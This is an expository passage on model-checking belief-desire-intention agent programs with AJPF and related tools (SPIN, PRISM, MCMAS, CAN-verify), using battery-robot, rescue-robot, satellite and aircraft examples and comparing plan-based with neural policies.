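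The belief "working" in the first plan makes a correct formula possible:

□((B low and ¬B working) ⇒ (¬B low R ¬B working))

This means that if the robot is not working and believes its battery is low, it does not begin work until it has dropped that belief.

Dennis and colleagues argue that the crucial property of such an agent is that it never deliberately makes a choice it believes to be unsafe. They therefore replace "nothing bad ever happens", □¬bad, with a claim about the agent's beliefs. They write this claim as □B ¬bad, which means that the agent always believes nothing bad happens, but they explain it as "the agent never believes that something bad happens", which would be □¬B bad. An agent with no belief either way satisfies only the second formula.

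### A rescue robot and a satellite

In one example, a robot searches a 3-by-3 grid for a buried person. At each square, a random percept determines whether the robot detects a person. AJPF verified that if the robot never believes it sees a person, it eventually believes it has visited every square.

This result does not prove that the robot finds anyone. To prove that it finds the person, Dennis and colleagues added three assumptions: the sensors are accurate, the robot is always where it believes it is, and the person stays still. An automatic theorem prover then completed the proof. Without the third assumption the proof fails, because the robot and the person might never be in the same square at the same time.

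A second example is an agent that keeps a satellite in formation. Each of the satellite's three thrusters has two fuel lines, so the agent can switch lines if one ruptures. The developers had tested the program in simulation and on a hardware test facility, but AJPF still found cases that the program did not handle, such as a thruster that reports a fault again after a successful repair. The developers added plans for these cases. The table gives three of the checks on the corrected program.

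| Faults allowed | Property | States | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | If planning and manoeuvres succeed, the agent eventually believes it is in position | 33 | 10 s |
| Any thruster | If planning succeeds, the agent eventually believes it is in position or that a thruster is broken | 16,609 | 1 h 18 min 42 s |
| Thruster x only | If planning, manoeuvres and repairs succeed, the agent eventually believes it is in position | 2,890 | 7 min 19 s |

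Including faults in all three thrusters would have made the last property's automaton too large to construct in a reasonable time. The proof therefore does not cover a satellite whose y or z thruster breaks.

The longest of these checks covered only about 3.5 states per second, because each transition involves running many Java instructions. An earlier comparison used a program in which two robots collect and burn rubbish on a 5-by-5 grid, and checked a property about the first robot's beliefs and intentions. AJPF took nine hours to explore 23,655 states. Previous work had translated a version of the same program for SPIN, a fast general-purpose model checker, which explored 333,413 states in 65 seconds. But that translation worked for only one agent language, and Dennis and colleagues describe writing such translations as tedious and prone to error.

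### Exporting the model to SPIN and PRISM

A later extension keeps AJPF for running the program but lets another tool check the property. In *Two-Stage Agent Program Verification*, Dennis, Fisher and Webster have AJPF export the transition system it builds. The exported file numbers each state and lists the basic statements that are true in it. SPIN or the probabilistic model checker PRISM can then read the file.

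One test of the export to SPIN used an agent that leads a formation of satellites, with six properties of increasing length. Checking the fifth property took 22 minutes and 14 seconds with AJPF alone and 22 minutes and 10 seconds with the export, of which SPIN took 16 seconds. Nearly all the time goes into running the agent's program, so a faster checker hardly helps when checking a single property.

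The benefit comes from reusing the model. The sixth property contains every basic statement in the other five, so one exported model could be used to check all six. Based on the published times, this would take about 23 minutes in total, whereas AJPF alone took 80 minutes for the first five and crashed on the sixth.

The export to PRISM adds probabilities. When the environment model picks an outcome at random, AJPF explores every option and labels each transition with its probability. In the main example, an unmanned aircraft has a program of three plans, one of which makes it evade when it believes a collision is coming. Its radar detects a possible collision 90% of the time. PRISM calculated a probability of 0.9 that the aircraft always evades when a collision is possible.

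That figure simply matches the radar's reliability, so it mainly confirms that the translation works. It also shows what a property about beliefs can miss. AJPF verified that if the aircraft believes a collision is coming, it eventually evades. The same aircraft fails to evade one time in ten, because it never acquires the belief. (The printed formula lacks a □, so strictly it covers only the start of a run, but the text describes the general claim.)

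### Checking a description of the agent

Other model checkers check a description of the agent instead of its program. In MCMAS, the checker inspired by interpreted systems, the user lists each agent's possible local states, the actions its protocol permits in each, and the rules for how the states change. For the battery robot, the protocol has two lines: charge if the battery is low, and otherwise do a job. The environment can include the battery's charge, with one transition for each amount that a job might use.

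MCMAS can then check directly that the charge never reaches 0. It stores sets of states as binary decision diagrams, which are compact graphs of true-or-false functions, so it doesn't have to visit states one at a time. It can also check what groups of agents can make happen. Dennis, Fisher and Webster suggest exporting AJPF's models to MCMAS to answer questions about strategies, but they leave this to future work.

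The weakness of this approach is that the description may differ from the software that runs. AJPF avoids this problem by checking the program itself, which gives a regulator who has to certify the system evidence about the deployed code.

However, a check of the program can depend on details of one interpreter. Xu, Rivoalen and colleagues point out in *CAN-verify* that Gwendolen takes only the first applicable plan, whereas the definitions of BDI languages usually allow any applicable plan. Their tool translates programs in CAN, another BDI language, into a mathematical model that follows the language's definition. It then explores all possible executions and uses PRISM to check the properties.

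One of their programs controls a drone that analyses dust and takes photographs at the same time. Both tasks need the memory and the storage, but the dust task takes the memory first and the photo task takes the storage first. If each task takes its first resource before the other has finished, neither can continue. The tool reported that the mission did not always succeed. Xu and colleagues suspected this conflict and changed "dust || photo", which runs the tasks in parallel, to "dust; photo", which runs them one after the other. The mission then always succeeded.

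Model size remains a problem even when translation is automatic. In another example, where a robot patrols a building, the time to construct the model rose exponentially with the number of floors, from a few seconds to a couple of hours for 20 floors.

### The same task as plans and as a network

The earlier version of the battery robot had a neural policy that read the charge and chose whether to work or go to the charger. The table compares checking that closed loop with checking the two plans in AJPF.

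| | Plans | Trained network |
|---|---|---|
| Where the state is | In the agent's beliefs, goals and intentions, and in the current percepts | In the environment, as the charge |
| What causes branching | Which percepts arrive after each action | How much charge a job uses |
| Number of states | A few: low or not low, at each point in a plan | 101, or infinitely many if the charge is a real number |
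| What properties can mention | Beliefs, goals, intentions, actions and percepts | The charge, and anything else stored in the environment state |
| What a counterexample contains | The beliefs and the selected plan at each step | The charge and the action at each step |
| How to repair a fault | Edit a plan | Retrain the network, or override it |
| What makes the check expensive | Many percepts or agents, and slow execution | Many neurons, many steps and loose bounds |

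Suppose the programmer forgets the guard on the first plan. Gwendolen then always selects that plan, even when the battery is low. AJPF returns a run in which the robot believes "low", still has the goal jobs_done, and selects the first plan. The programmer can find the faulty line from this run, because only a guard on that plan could have prevented the choice.

The programmer can repair the program by restoring the guard or by moving the charging plan to the top of the list. Both repairs work in Gwendolen. If the language definition lets the agent select any applicable plan, only restoring the guard works, because a robot with a low battery could still select the unguarded plan after the reordering.

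The network instead made the mistake of sending the robot to work at a charge of 4 or less. If the robot can start at 3, a counterexample shows it starting there, choosing to work and emptying its battery. This is enough to reproduce the failure, but it doesn't show which weights to change. Retraining with more examples of low charge may correct this decision but change others, and in Gross's taxi experiment one such correction made a working system fail. An edited BDI program must also be checked again, but its programmer can usually predict which decisions the edit affects.

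The check of the network has an advantage of its own, because it covers the whole system. As the predicate abstraction example showed, it can prove that a robot that starts with a full battery never runs out, despite the network's fault. AJPF with random percepts cannot prove this even for the correct plans, since on some of the runs it explores the warning never comes. To reach the same conclusion, the engineer must add two facts:

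- When the robot selects a plan, it believes "low" if its charge is below 30.
- A job never uses more than 20 units.

These facts and the property that AJPF verified together imply that the battery never runs out. The argument is short in this case, but for a flying aircraft, the corresponding facts about sensors and physics may be harder to establish than the program's property.

In return, the result for the plans does not depend on those facts. If the engineer installs a battery whose charge is a real number, the check of the plans stays the same, but the check of the network has to handle infinitely many states.

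### Where beliefs come from

Other software has to compare the charge with the threshold of 30 and report "low", because the two plans don't contain that number. Dennis and colleagues call this component an abstraction engine. In the satellite, it turns readings such as a fuel pressure of 65.3 into statements such as "thruster x is broken". Its code also lists every belief that the sensors can cause, and the researchers used this list to decide which percepts the random environment should supply.

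A threshold on one reading is easy to inspect, but a belief such as "there is a person here" may depend on a camera image, in which case a neural network probably produces it. AJPF's result about the plans still holds, because the check covered both cases, person and no person, at every step. But whether the robot finds the person depends on the network's accuracy, and verifying that is as hard as verifying any policy that relies on a camera.

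A neural policy that reads the sensors directly needs no such list of beliefs, so the designer does not have to decide in advance which distinctions matter. The agent can respond differently to charges of 31 and 90, which the two plans treat alike. But the policy has no beliefs or goals that a property could refer to. An engineer can label a region of environment states "low", but the label describes the environment, and the network may not use the distinction.

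Random percepts also multiply the cases to check. With n independent yes-or-no percepts, there are 2^n combinations after every action, so ten percepts give 1,024. Many combinations may be physically impossible, and if a property fails because of one of them, the engineer has to add an assumption that excludes it. Dennis and colleagues prefer to write these assumptions into the property, where a reader can see them, instead of hiding them in the code of a simulated world.

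### Programs that direct learned components

A system can also use a BDI program for its high-level decisions and neural networks for the rest. *The MCAPL Framework including the Agent Infrastructure Layer and Agent Java Pathfinder* (Dennis, 2018) lists EASS, a variant of Gwendolen for programming systems that combine an agent with continuous control.

Suppose the BDI program decides when the battery robot should recharge, and a network drives it to the charger. AJPF can treat the whole drive as one action that may succeed or fail. A check of the closed loop can show that the robot reaches the charger within, say, 50 steps from every point in some region. If AJPF has proved that the robot eventually recharges whenever drives succeed, the two results prove that it recharges, provided every drive starts in that region. The programmer can add this condition to the plan's guard. The sensors must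 also be accurate, because the guard tests the program's beliefs about the robot's position, while the result about the network concerns the robot's actual position.

*Heterogeneous Verification of an Autonomous Curiosity Rover* (2020) divided the work in a similar way for a simulated Mars rover, though not specifically for learned components. It used AJPF for the agent, the program verifier Dafny for the interface between the agent and its environment, and FDR4 for a model of the software that carries out actions. It also used these formal models to guide the generation of monitors that check the assumptions while the rover operates. Monitors would be especially useful for a learned component that nobody has fully verified, since the agent could change its plan when an assumption fails.

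*An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* (2026) recommends a BDI agent for a system's executive decisions, partly because AJPF can check the same Gwendolen code that the agent will run. The check happens beforehand, so it does not slow the agent down. The paper also suggests translating verified properties into ordinary language, so that people without training in logic can judge whether the properties match the system's requirements.

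BDI programs can also include learned components. *Integrating Machine Learning into Belief-Desire-Intention Agents* (2025) surveys this field and cites work on BDI agents with reinforcement learning, neural networks for planning, and agents built on language models. How much of a proof still holds depends on what the agent learns. If a network only chooses among the applicable plans, AJPF can make that choice at random during the check, and the result then holds for any network in this role. The battery robot passes such a check when the guards of its two plans exclude each other, but the version that relies on the order of the plans fails.

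A language model that writes new plans is harder to cover with model checking. *Architectures for Building Agentic AI* (2025) describes a division of labour for this case, in which generative models may propose beliefs and draft plans, but explicit rules in a BDI-style architecture determine whether to adopt them. A filter can require a feasibility check or human approval before a proposal becomes an intention, and monitors check whether the conditions for the plan still hold.

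A proof about the old set of plans does not cover a plan the language model adds later. The filter could run a model checker on the enlarged program before it adopts the plan. Checks for the satellite took from seconds to more than an hour, so this approach suits plans drafted before a mission better than plans the agent needs within moments.
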